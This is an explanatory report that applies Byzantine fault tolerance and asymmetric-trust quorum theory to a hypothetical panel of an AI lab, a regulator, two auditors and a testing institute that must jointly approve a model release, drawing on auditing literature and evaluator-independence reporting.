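# How AI Labs, Regulators and Auditors Can Reach a Shared Safety Decision When They Distrust Different Parties

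## The decision, the parties and how they can fail

Asymmetric trust is a model in distributed computing, the study of how separate machines can act together when some of them may fail. Each participant makes its own assumption about which of the others might lie, collude or break down. Researchers use the model to work out when the participants can still reach a common decision, and what kind of decision it can be. Organisations that oversee AI can be in a similar position when several of them have to settle one question about an AI system and each suspects different members of the group.

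Suppose that a company has finished training a model and wants to put it on the market. It may do so only if a group of organisations, itself included, agrees that the release is acceptable. The group has five members:

- L, the lab that built the model
- G, the government regulator
- A1, an auditor whose fees L pays
- A2, an auditor whose fees come from other sources
- S, a public institute that tests AI systems

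The five are a hypothetical example. Technical papers call each member of such a group a process, but "party" is a more natural word for organisations.

### What counts as a failure

*Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) calls a process *correct* if it follows its protocol, and *faulty* if it crashes or departs from the protocol in any way. Computer scientists call such unrestricted faults Byzantine. The definition does not depend on motive, so A1 is faulty if it deletes a bad test result to please L, G is faulty if it never replies, and S is faulty if an intruder has rewritten its reports.

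Most of the problems described below come from *equivocation*, which means telling different parties different things about the same matter. For example, L equivocates if it tells G that its tests found no dangerous capability but tells S that they found one. Each account is coherent on its own, so G and S can detect the lie only by comparing what L told them.

A party can also follow the procedure exactly and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose A2 runs every test the group agreed on, reports the results accurately and clears a dangerous model because the tests didn't reveal the danger. A2 is *honest but wrong*, and it still counts as a correct party in the technical sense. No agreement procedure can correct this kind of error. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave Byzantine faults their name, describes the same limit for machines. A faulty sensor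 may supply a meaningless reading, and the paper's method can guarantee only that every processor uses the same reading. The paper recommends several separate sensors for any important input. Using several auditors can help in the same way, but if A1, A2 and S all run the same test suite, three clean reports are only slightly better evidence than one, because all three parties can miss the same danger.

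*Safety* and *liveness* also have narrower meanings here than in ordinary talk about AI. Safety means that the group never makes a wrong or conflicting decision, where "wrong" means contrary to the agreed rule. If L ships the model believing that the group said yes, while A2 and S believe that it said no, safety has failed. If all five follow the rule in good faith and clear a dangerous model, safety in this sense has still held. Liveness means that the group eventually decides. A procedure needs both because, as Cachin and Tackmann remark, achieving only one is trivial. A panel could achieve safety by never ruling on anything, or liveness by letting each member do as they please.

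### Why three parties fail and four succeed

Under the simplest assumption about failure, everyone accepts that up to *f* of the *n* parties might be faulty, and nobody claims to know which. Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* showed that equivocation defeats any traditional three-processor scheme, although engineers had believed that three processors could cope with one faulty processor. Coping with *f* faulty parties requires *n* to be at least 3*f* + 1.

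Take L, G and A1 alone, and let L report its test result to the other two. A sound procedure has to meet two requirements. All correct receivers must act on the same report, and if L is correct, they must act on the report that L actually sent. Now suppose that G hears "clear" from L, and then hears from A1 that L told it "not clear". Two stories fit. In one, L is correct and A1 is lying about what it heard. In the other, L told G one thing and A1 another, and A1 is passing on the truth. G receives exactly the same messages in both cases, so it must respond in the same way. The story with the honest lab forces its hand: there G has to accept "clear", hence it has to accept "clear" in the other story too. But A1 can reason in just the same way about the "not clear" that it received. When L is the liar, G therefore acts on "clear" and A1 on "not clear", and the two correct parties have split.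 Decentralized Thoughts' *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), a post on a blog about distributed computing, puts the result informally: when two parties accuse each other without proof, the third cannot decide whom to trust. (Lamport and colleagues warn their readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, and refer them to the earlier paper for the rigorous proof.)

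With S added, L sends its report to G, A1 and S. Each of the three tells the other two what it received, then adopts the majority of its three values, counting a missing message as a fixed default. If L is correct and reports "clear" but A1 lies, G holds "clear" from L, "clear" relayed by S, and whatever A1 invented. The majority is "clear", and S reaches the same answer. If L is the liar, then G, A1 and S are all correct and accurately relay what they received, so all three hold the same three values and adopt the same majority, though that value may be false.

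The limit extends to larger groups. Suppose a procedure let six parties tolerate two faulty ones. Three parties could then run it by each playing two of the six roles. One faulty party would control only two roles, which the procedure can tolerate, so the three parties could tolerate one faulty member. Since three parties cannot do that, no such procedure exists. The five-party panel can therefore tolerate one faulty member. Adding a sixth member would not change that, but adding a seventh would raise the number to two.

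Accepting approximate agreement does not reduce the share of parties that must be loyal. Lamport and colleagues, who describe the problem using generals planning an attack, also considered generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another. More than two-thirds of them must still be loyal, because two times set far enough apart can stand for yes and no, so any method for agreeing on an approximate time would also settle a yes-or-no decision. The same threshold would apply to parties that only had to agree on an approximate release date.

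Signatures do help, provided that a party can tell when a message is missing, which in practice means that replies have a deadline. In the three-party story, A1 could invent what L had told it. If every statement carries a signature that nobody can forge, A1 can no longer do this, and two contradictory statements signed by L expose L as the liar. Lamport and colleagues give a procedure for signed messages that works with any number of traitors, and three parties are enough to handle one traitor.

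Without a known deadline, agreement is again impossible once a third or more of the parties may be faulty. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, by Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, studies such systems, including ones where an upper limit on delivery time exists but nobody knows it in advance. *On the impossibility of Byzantine agreement for n=3f in partial synchrony* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) sets out the theorem and adds that a trusted system of signatures does not remove the limit. Suppose L signs "clear" for G and "not clear" for A1, and the messages between G and A1 run late. G cannot wait for A1 indefinitely, since A1 might be faulty and never write, and A1 has the same problem with G. Both therefore act before they can compare what L signed. L's signatures will eventually prove that it was faulty, but only after the model has been released. A panel faces this problem when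 its regulator may take as long as it likes. An enforced deadline prevents it, provided that every correct party can meet the deadline.

### Quorums and the three-set test

A *quorum* is a set of parties whose matching statements are enough for a given party to act. When all parties share one assumption about failure, they can all use the same quorums. Any two quorums must share at least one correct party, which protects safety. Whichever parties fail, at least one quorum must contain none of them, which protects liveness.

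In the illustration, with one possible fault among five parties, a decision needs matching statements from a quorum of four. Three are too few because two quorums of three, such as {L, A1, S} and {G, A2, S}, may share only S. If S equivocates, L and A1 will count three votes for release while G and A2 count three against. Quorums of four avoid this because any two of them share at least three parties, and four parties can still decide if the fifth goes silent. With two possible faults, no quorum size works. Two parties may go silent, so a quorum can have at most three members, and two quorums of three may share only one party, which may lie. In general, a quorum can have at most *n* − *f* members, and two quorums of that size may share as few as *n* − 2*f*. That overlap must exceed *f*, which again requires *n* to exceed 3*f*.

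These figures hold when a faulty party can suppress a report but cannot alter it unnoticed. *Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) also covers reports without signatures, where a reader must find a version that comes from more than *f* parties, so that at least one of them is not faulty. In that case *n* must exceed 4*f*. The five-party panel can still tolerate one faulty member, but it is the smallest panel that can.

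Counting ignores which parties are more likely to fail together. Malkhi and Reiter replaced the number with a list of *fail-prone sets*, groups of parties that could all be faulty at the same time. Their examples were servers that an attacker might capture together because they share an administrator or run identical hardware and software. In the illustration, {L, A1} is an obvious candidate because L pays A1. The list can omit any set contained in a larger one on the list, since a procedure that works when L and A1 both fail also works when only one of them does.

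For a shared list, suitable quorums exist exactly when no three fail-prone sets together contain all the parties. Cachin and Tackmann call this the Q3 condition and credit it to Malkhi and Reiter and to Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer. Hirt and Maurer reached it while studying a different problem, joint computation on private inputs, in *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation*. If the list consists of all the sets of *f* parties, the condition becomes the familiar *n* > 3*f*, because three such sets can together contain up to 3*f* parties.

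Suppose all five parties in the illustration accept the list {L, A1}, {G}, {A2}, {S}. Any three of these sets leave out at least one party, so the condition holds. The panel can tolerate two faulty parties if they are L and A1, whereas the bare count would have allowed only one. Each quorum consists of everyone outside one of the listed sets. For example, the quorum that excludes L and A1 is {G, A2, S}.

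If the parties also suspect that G and S could fail together, because the same government funds both, the list becomes {L, A1}, {G, S}, {A2}. These three sets cover the whole panel, so the condition fails and no choice of quorums can meet both requirements. The quorum that leaves out L and A1 is {G, A2, S}, and the quorum that leaves out G and S is {L, A1, A2}. They share only A2, which is itself on the list. A2 could tell L and A1 that it approves and G and S that it refuses, producing two opposite decisions, each backed by a full quorum.

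### One shared list is too much to ask

All of these results assume that the parties hold the same list. That is reasonable for a cluster of computers under one operator, because the operator writes the list. L and G have no common operator, and they distrust different parties. No panel member needs to believe all of the list that failed earlier. G may worry only about the lab and the auditor it pays. L may worry that the regulator and the public institute will give in to the same minister, and A1 may doubt only A2, its competitor. Each of these beliefs would pass the three-set test on its own, but they fail it when combined into one common list.

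The panel could instead impose one member's list on the rest, but then the others have no reason to rely on the outcome. A regulator that suspects L and A1 of acting together gains nothing from a guarantee that holds only if they do not. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026) makes explicit another implicit assumption of symmetric trust, that the common quorums allow for whatever failures actually occur. With separate lists, some parties may have foreseen those failures while others did not.

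Cachin and Tackmann assume that trust is inherently subjective, since misbehaviour takes many forms and each participant judges the others from its own position. They are writing about computer networks, but the assumption is, if anything, more plausible for organisations, which have competitors and paymasters. Their model lets every party keep its own list, called its trust assumption, and replaces Q3 with the B3 condition, a test over pairs of parties. *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* (2025) is one of the papers that have since developed the model.

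A brief search found no work that applies asymmetric trust to AI labs, regulators and auditors. The nearest proposal is about AI systems rather than organisations. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) suggests running several AI modules in parallel on the same input and having them vote on the output, with four modules needed to tolerate one faulty module. It recommends isolating the modules from one another and designing them differently so that one flaw does not affect them all. In one example, four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person, so the car drives on. This is the right result if the fifth module is faulty, but if the other four follow the protocol but misclassify the object, the vote overrules the only module that detected the person.

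In that design, an engineer chooses the modules and fixes how many of them may fail, so trust is symmetric from the start. A panel of institutions has no such engineer. The theorems are about computers, and extending them to labs, regulators and auditors is this report's own analogy. They apply only to the extent that the parties can state whom they suspect and commit to a procedure in advance.

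## Listing which parties could fail together

To write its trust assumption, a party has to decide which of the others could be faulty at the same time. Malkhi and Reiter grouped servers by what they had in common, such as an administrator, and the same method works for organisations. For each possible cause of failure, such as a payment, a shared test tool or pressure from one government, the party lists every party that the cause could make faulty together. The largest groups become its fail-prone sets.

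A party leaves itself off its own list. The guarantees cover only correct parties, so a party loses no protection by assuming it is one of them.

Listing two groups separately also assumes that they will not both fail during the same decision. Suppose G lists {L, A1} because L pays A1, and {S} because someone might break into S's computers. If G thinks the payment and the break-in could both cause failures during the same decision, it has to list {L, A1, S} as a single group. A cautious party's list can therefore grow quickly, and the party needs evidence to decide which groups to include.

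### Who pays and who grants access

In the illustration, L and A1 could fail together because L chooses A1 and pays its fees. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. It describes auditors chosen by the audited company as lenient, because they want to be chosen again. It says auditors appointed by a public body have more reason to do good work, since that is how they get reappointed. These are idealised types drawn from the auditing literature, and the comparison did not measure how well any of the nine arrangements worked. The paper also notes that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest of their own, for example because they also sell consulting.

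AI evaluators report similar pressure. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalls evaluators telling her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool.

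An evaluator can refuse fees and still depend on the company for access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on a security incident at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general terms of the engagement. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected its judgment during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

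Under the definitions used here, METR was not faulty merely because it accepted those terms. An auditor is faulty if it hides a result that the agreed procedure requires it to disclose, but not if it lets a company make redactions that the procedure allows. Readers may be missing the same fact in both cases, so a panel has to settle redaction rights before it can say what counts as a fault.

Companies also control how much time evaluators get. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an assessment by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model, but SecureBio received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators follow says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, as a correct party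 should, but it was less likely to find a problem.

Funding from other sources can create different groups that could fail together. METR lists foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its funding page gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot use it to tell how much METR relies on any one of them. Funding rules can also change. An undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* described METR as open to donations from individual lab employees, within limits that included keeping them below half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In the illustration, A2 resembles METR in taking no fees from L. If S paid a large part of A2's costs, {A2, S} would be a candidate for the list, but the example assumes that S does not.

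Staff can link two parties even when their accounts are separate. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to employees'. NPR points out that Accenture already had another business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of its AI tools. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them. If A2's people worked at L in this way, the other parties might have to consider {L, A2} too.

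These accounts show pressures that several evaluators share, though none shows an evaluator falsifying a result. Shared pressures are weaker evidence than falsification, but they are enough to justify listing a group. A party lists a fail-prone set to record a failure it wants to be protected against, whether or not it expects that failure.

### Shared models and test tools

Auditors with separate funding may still use the same AI model to run tests or grade answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often such models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of them, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

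On the first dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling, *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), converts the average correlation *r* among *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent votes, which is about 2.2 for the nine judges. Adding more judges at the same correlation can't raise this number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

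Choosing models from different companies barely helped. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.9. Human panels did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, though that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. Kohli's tasks are also much simpler than a safety audit, and the majority label may be wrong on ambiguous items. The results still give A1 and A2 good reason not to assume that models from different suppliers make independent errors.

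These judges were honest but wrong, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) studies what happens when enough such parties make the same mistake. Every member of a quorum follows the procedure, signs its own judgment and tells everyone the same thing, yet the quorum approves something it should have rejected. He and Yu prove that no rule based only on who voted and how they voted can rule this out. The same votes could arrive whether the proposal was good or bad, so the rule needs further assurance, such as a trusted check or a limit on how many parties can make the same mistake.

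They therefore count honest mistakes separately from faults. Suppose that *N* parties vote, that up to *f* of them may be faulty and that a decision needs *q* votes. Let *e* be the largest number of correct parties that might endorse the same bad proposal, and *u* the largest number that might fail to endorse a good one. Both are estimates that hold with some stated probability. Three conditions are then sufficient:

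- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that a bad proposal cannot collect enough votes
- 2*q* − *N* > *f*, so that two conflicting decisions cannot both pass
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a good proposal can still pass

The second condition is the overlap rule that gave the five-party panel its quorum of four. With that quorum and one faulty party, the panel still blocks a dangerous model if two correct parties endorse it, but not if three do. If A1, A2 and S all use a test suite that misses the danger, and L lies, the model gets the four votes it needs even though G refuses. The third condition doesn't allow even one correct party to wrongly withhold its vote from a safe model, because the faulty party may withhold its vote too, leaving only three votes.

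One could instead put A1, A2 and S on the list as a fail-prone set because they share a test suite, but this would treat honest mistakes as possible lies and require more parties. He and Yu calculate that if every mistaken endorser counts as faulty, *N* must be at least 3(*f* + *e*) + 1. With one faulty party and two mistaken ones, that means ten parties, whereas five satisfy the separate conditions. Shared blind spots should therefore be counted in the estimate of *e*. A shared tool belongs on the list only if someone could use it to make the auditors depart from the procedure, as L could if it hosted the software through which A1 and A2 file their reports and were able to alter what they send.

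That estimate is hard to make. For this, He and Yu propose testing a panel on cases with known answers and repeating the tests when a model or tool changes. Few such cases will exist for release decisions, because the most serious dangers may never have occurred.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, offer a way to look for these links before there are enough cases to measure. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three matters and take the lowest grade as the result:

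- Control: who appoints and pays the auditor. An organisation that the audited company pays ranks below one that another party appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access.
- Shared components: whether the auditor's AI tools have the same model, software or host as the system under audit.
- Evidence: who could have altered the records without the auditor noticing.

Suppose A2 has the highest grade for control but uses a copy of L's model to examine L's logs. A2 gets 0 for shared components, so the whole audit gets 0. A person who repeats an important check without the model would avoid that particular link to L. If nobody knows whether two parties share a component, Ghanem and Al-Bander do not count them as independent.

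Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering to explain why extra auditors may add so little. Let *g* be the chance that a shared component makes every auditor miss a fault, and *m* the chance that each auditor independently misses it otherwise. The chance that all *k* auditors miss it is then *g* + (1 − *g*)*m*ᵏ. If, to take invented figures, *g* is 20% and *m* is 30%, one auditor misses the fault 44% of the time and three all miss it about 22% of the time, but adding more can't bring the figure below 20%. Ghanem and Al-Bander's results also rest on assumed values, including their calculation that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent finds only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect.

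### What an auditor can vouch for

An auditor can be independent and honest and still know little about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an audit has established.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can vouch for | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; use of several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no dangerous capability, and the documents show no glaring gaps | Capabilities that are hard to bring out, practice that differs from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
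| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, company records and staff | A sample of the company's tests gave the reported results, and staff followed the release rules in the cases examined | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | The company has not hidden a major training run or made a material misstatement | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware, collusion among several parties |
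| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The assurance level determines how far a lie by L can spread. At AAL-1, A2 takes most of L's statements at face value, so L can deceive it without corrupting it. A2 is then still a correct party, but its report repeats L's false statements. G may treat A2's approval as a second opinion when much of it is based on what L said. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself, though it still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it.

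At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues assume that at least one auditor is honest and competent. This is close to a trust assumption, since it allows any group of auditors to fail together except the whole group. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit, so A1 could not carry one out while L pays its fees.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year, given investment, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 no earlier than 2027. They roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. But the levels also show how little the cheaper audits can establish.

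### Five lists and two kinds of error

In the illustration, G, A2 and S all think L's payments could compromise A1, so they list L and A1 together. They regard the other possible failures as separate. L and A1 each think any one of the other parties could fail.

| Party | Trust assumption |
|---|---|
| L | {G}, {A1}, {A2}, {S} |
| A1 | {L}, {G}, {A2}, {S} |
| G | {L, A1}, {A2}, {S} |
| A2 | {L, A1}, {G}, {S} |
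| S | {L, A1}, {A2}, {G} |

This is a mild case of asymmetric trust. The parties agree on which causes matter, and their lists differ only because each party leaves itself off its own. If one party fails, or L and A1 fail together, every correct party has allowed for the failure and is therefore wise. Any other combination of failures makes every correct party naive.

Suppose that G and S both give in to the same minister. The lists made by L, A1 and A2 omit this case, because they include G and S failing separately but not together. L can act on matching statements from {L, A1, G, S}, because that quorum leaves out only A2. A2 can act on {G, A2, S}, which leaves out L and A1. G and S tell L and A1 that they approve the release, and tell A2 that they refuse it. If L and A1 favour release and A2 opposes it, L has a full quorum for releasing the model and A2 has one against. G and S could also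 block L by staying silent, since every quorum that L accepts has four members and only three parties would be left.

L might try to avoid this by adding {G, S} to its list, but that creates the same conflict that ruled out the shared list {L, A1}, {G, S}, {A2}. L now needs a quorum without G and S, while G still needs one without L and A1. These quorums can overlap only in A2, which both L and G already suspect. No other choice of quorums helps as long as both want to be able to decide without the parties they suspect.

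L's list is now too long for the panel to agree safely, even though G has not changed its list. L might have good reason for its suspicion, or it might be exaggerating to prevent a decision. If the suspicion is justified, deleting {G, S} from the list only makes L naive again when the two fail. The panel would do better to remove the cause of the suspicion, for example by finding S funding that the minister does not control.

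### Whether discussion could settle the lists

Before changing S's funding, L and A2 might try to agree on whether G and S could really fail together. A theorem in Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gives some reason for hope. Suppose two people begin with the same probabilities, receive different private information and update correctly on it. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

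The two can reach agreement by sharing only their estimates, not the information behind them. Suppose L puts the chance of a joint failure at 10% and A2 puts it at 1%. A2 can infer that L has probably seen something worrying and raise its own estimate, while L can infer that A2 has probably seen something reassuring and lower its own. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis, 1982) later showed that when there are finitely many possibilities, announcing and revising the estimates in turn leads to agreement after a finite number of rounds.

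The weak point here is the assumption that the parties share starting probabilities, which Aumann calls a common prior. L may have spent years dealing with regulators that changed course after an election, while A2 may have worked mostly with public bodies that resisted political pressure. If both reason from the same general beliefs about institutions, each can learn from the other's experience. But if they began with different beliefs about how often governments interfere, they can know each other's figures exactly and still disagree. AI oversight has few past decisions that could bring those beliefs closer together.

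The parties also have to believe each other. G has listed L as possibly faulty, so it cannot assume that L's stated probability is sincere. The discussion then depends on the trust it was supposed to establish. Confidential contracts are easier to deal with, because the parties can disclose them or show them to someone they all accept. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which would remove disagreements that exist only because one party has not seen the accounts.

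Parties that agree on the probabilities may still make different lists. L and A2 might both put the chance that G and S fail together at 3%, but L might list anything above 1%, because a wrong decision could ruin it, while A2 lists only what exceeds 5%. Aumann's theorem is about their beliefs and doesn't cover how much risk they should accept. Discussion could also make the lists longer. If L persuades A1 and A2 that G and S may fail together, the three will agree about the danger, but the panel will still have no workable set of quorums.

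## Testing whether a common decision is possible

The panel lost its workable quorums when L put {G, S} on its list, although L's list was internally consistent. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (2025) points out that this limits a participant's choice of trust assumption, which must also be compatible with everyone else's. The B3 condition tests that compatibility by comparing the lists two at a time, which a panel of five can do on paper.

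### What the condition requires

The test applies to every pair of parties. It combines one fail-prone set from each party's list with a group that both parties think could fail together. If any such combination includes the whole panel, the lists fail the test.

In symbols, let *P* be the set of all parties, and let *i* and *j* be any two of them. The lists satisfy B3 if

*F*ᵢ ∪ *F*ⱼ ∪ *F*ᵢⱼ ≠ *P*

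for every set *F*ᵢ on *i*'s list, every set *F*ⱼ on *j*'s list, and every group *F*ᵢⱼ that fits inside a set on *i*'s list and also inside a set on *j*'s list. The common group *F*ᵢⱼ may be smaller than the sets it fits inside. In the original lists, G has {L, A1} and L has {A1}, so both consider the failure of A1 alone possible. The common group may also be empty.

If all the parties hold the same list, B3 becomes the Q3 condition. B3 is easier to satisfy with separate lists, because the common group has to be one that both parties foresaw. The theory guarantees consistent decisions only for wise parties. If L and A1 fail together, and G allowed for this but another party did not, that party has no guarantee that its decision will match G's.

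The test is quicker when parties leave themselves off their own lists, as the panel's members do. G is neither on its own list nor in any group that it shares with another party, so the three sets can contain G only if the other party lists it. Likewise, they can contain the other party only if G lists that party. A pair can therefore fail the test only if each suspects the other.

Damgård, Desmedt and colleagues introduced the condition in 2007 in *Secure Protocols with Asymmetric Trust*, while studying broadcast, where one party sends a statement to all the others and the receivers must end up with the same version. They also required a correct sender's statement to reach every wise receiver unchanged, even if the sender was naive. They stated that this is possible without signatures exactly when B3 holds, but left the proof to a longer version of the paper. Cachin and Tackmann restated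 the result for quorums and proved it.

### Why no cleverer choice of quorums can help

The proof has two halves. For the first, suppose that the lists satisfy B3, and for each set on a party's list, give that party a quorum consisting of everyone outside the set. If the failures fall within one of a party's listed sets, that party has a quorum with no faulty member, so it can still act.

The remaining step is to show that two parties won't act on conflicting answers. The parties missing from any one of G's quorums form a set on G's list, and those missing from any one of A2's quorums form a set on A2's list. For any group that both G and A2 think could fail together, B3 guarantees that at least one party is outside that group and both of these sets. That party is therefore in both quorums. So if G and A2 both allowed for the failures that occurred, their quorums share a correct party, which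 won't tell G one thing and A2 another.

For the other half, suppose that the lists fail B3, so that a set from G's list, a set from A2's list and a common group together contain everyone. G must be able to act when its listed set fails, so it needs a quorum that avoids that set. A2 needs a quorum that avoids its own listed set for the same reason. Any party in both quorums is outside both listed sets, so it must belong to the common group. Everyone the two quorums share could therefore be faulty, and could tell G that the model passed and A2 that it did not.

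This second half makes no assumption about how the parties picked their quorums, so a panel that fails the test can't fix the problem by redesigning its voting rule. It has to change its lists or its membership. A panel that passes may still be unable to settle some questions. *Symmetry all the way down* explains that settling them also depends on how far correct parties can rely on one another after the failures that actually occur.

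### The original panel passes narrowly

With the five original lists, the table gives a worst case for each pair: the choice of sets that leaves out the fewest parties.

| Pair | Set from the first party's list | Set from the second party's list | Group on both lists | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and A1 | {A1} | {L} | {G} | A2, S |
| L and G | {G} | {L, A1} | {A2} | S |
| L and A2 | {A2} | {L, A1} | {G} | S |
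| L and S | {S} | {L, A1} | {G} | A2 |
| A1 and G | {G} | {L, A1} | {A2} | S |
| A1 and A2 | {A2} | {L, A1} | {G} | S |
| A1 and S | {S} | {L, A1} | {G} | A2 |
| G and A2 | {A2} | {G} | {L, A1} | S |
| G and S | {S} | {G} | {L, A1} | A2 |
| A2 and S | {S} | {A2} | {L, A1} | G |

Every pair leaves out at least one party, so the panel passes, but nine of the ten pairs leave out only one. For example, G uses the quorum {L, A1, G, S} when it suspects A2, and A2 uses {L, A1, A2, S} when it suspects G. Both quorums include L, A1 and S, but G and A2 both think that L and A1 might lie together. If L and A1 do lie together, only S keeps the two decisions consistent.

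The lists need not be alike. Cachin and Tackmann give an example with five processes. Processes 1, 2 and 4 each allow for any one other process to fail. Process 3 allows for two failures at once, one from {1, 2} and one from {4, 5}, while process 5 lists only {2, 4}. These separate lists satisfy B3, but pooling them into one shared list would fail the Q3 test because {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3} would together cover all five processes.

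In a smaller example from Damgård and colleagues, L suspects only G, G suspects only A1, and A1 suspects only L. They pass the test because no two suspect each other, although three parties sharing one list of suspects cannot cope with a single liar. The two results are consistent. If G turns out to be the liar, L is the only wise party left, because L allowed for it and A1 did not. G then has no second wise party to set against L, though A1 may be misled. Separate lists make the test easier to pass partly because parties that guess wrong get weaker guarantees.

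### Somebody has to see all the lists

A party that knows only its own list can't run the test, so Damgård and colleagues assume that the parties make their beliefs public. They consider this a small burden, since the parties would also have to discuss those beliefs to agree on one shared list. *Symmetry all the way down* describes a trusted third party that instead collects the lists, checks B3 and sends the full set to everyone. Where participants keep their lists private, designers commonly just assume that the lists are compatible, and offer no guarantee if they aren't.

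Organisations would find it harder than computers to publish their lists. A regulator may not want to announce that it thinks a company and two auditors could conspire, especially without evidence that they have. The panel could give the lists to a clerk instead. If the clerk then sends every list to every member, the members need little trust in the clerk because they can all repeat the calculation, but they still see what the others think of them.

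### Two lists that leave nobody in between

Now suppose L hosts the software both auditors use to file their reports. G fears that L could alter the reports, so G changes its list to {L, A1, A2}, {S}. L fears that one minister could pressure both G and S, so L changes its list to {G, S}, {A1}, {A2}.

Together, the sets {G, S} and {L, A1, A2} contain all five parties, even with an empty common group. L can decide without G and S using the quorum {L, A1, A2}, and G can decide without L and the auditors using the quorum {G, S}. These quorums have no member in common, so the parties can split even if nobody lies, whereas the split in the earlier example required somebody to equivocate. If L and the auditors honestly judge the model safe while G and S honestly judge it dangerous, L has a full quorum for release and G has one against it.

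The new lists also make three other pairs fail the test. L and S fail because they both suspect A2, and {A2} together with {G, S} and {L, A1} covers the panel. G fails with A1 and with A2 in the same way, because both auditors also suspect S.

Signatures and an enforced deadline would solve only part of the problem. Damgård and colleagues show that with both, every party can receive the same statements whatever the lists contain. But some joint tasks, such as computing a result from the parties' private inputs, still require that no two sets from their lists together include everyone. This panel fails that condition because {G, S} and {L, A1, A2} together include all five parties. The proof treats each of these sets as one person, so a procedure that worked for this panel would also work for two people who distrust each other. Two such people cannot, for example, flip a coin that both can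 be sure is fair.

### Adding parties between the two sides

The panel could add a sixth party, X, such as a testing institute in another country. L's quorum without G and S becomes {L, A1, A2, X}, and G's quorum without L and the auditors becomes {G, S, X}. If X is correct, it gives L and G the same answer, so the two quorums cannot support conflicting answers.

This repair works only if L and G make the right assumptions about X. If L thinks that X would give in to the same minister as G and S, its set grows to {G, S, X}, and the two sides' sets again cover the panel. For the same reason, G must keep X out of {L, A1, A2}. Even if both keep X separate, the repair fails if they both list {X} by itself, because {X} is then a group that both consider able to fail, and together with the other two sets it covers the panel.

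However, not everyone has to consider X neutral. L may suspect X on its own, provided that G does not. If X then lies, L and G may still reach opposite decisions, but G accepted that risk when it left X off its list.

If both L and G suspect X, they need a second addition, Y, so that their quorums overlap in X and Y. Each may suspect X alone and Y alone, because if one lies, the other still keeps the two decisions consistent. L and G must not both list {X, Y} as a single group, and neither may add X or Y to the group it already fears on the other side. It is safest if nobody has reason to list X and Y together. Two institutes financed by one foundation might count as one, so X and Y should not share a funder, a government or a test suite.

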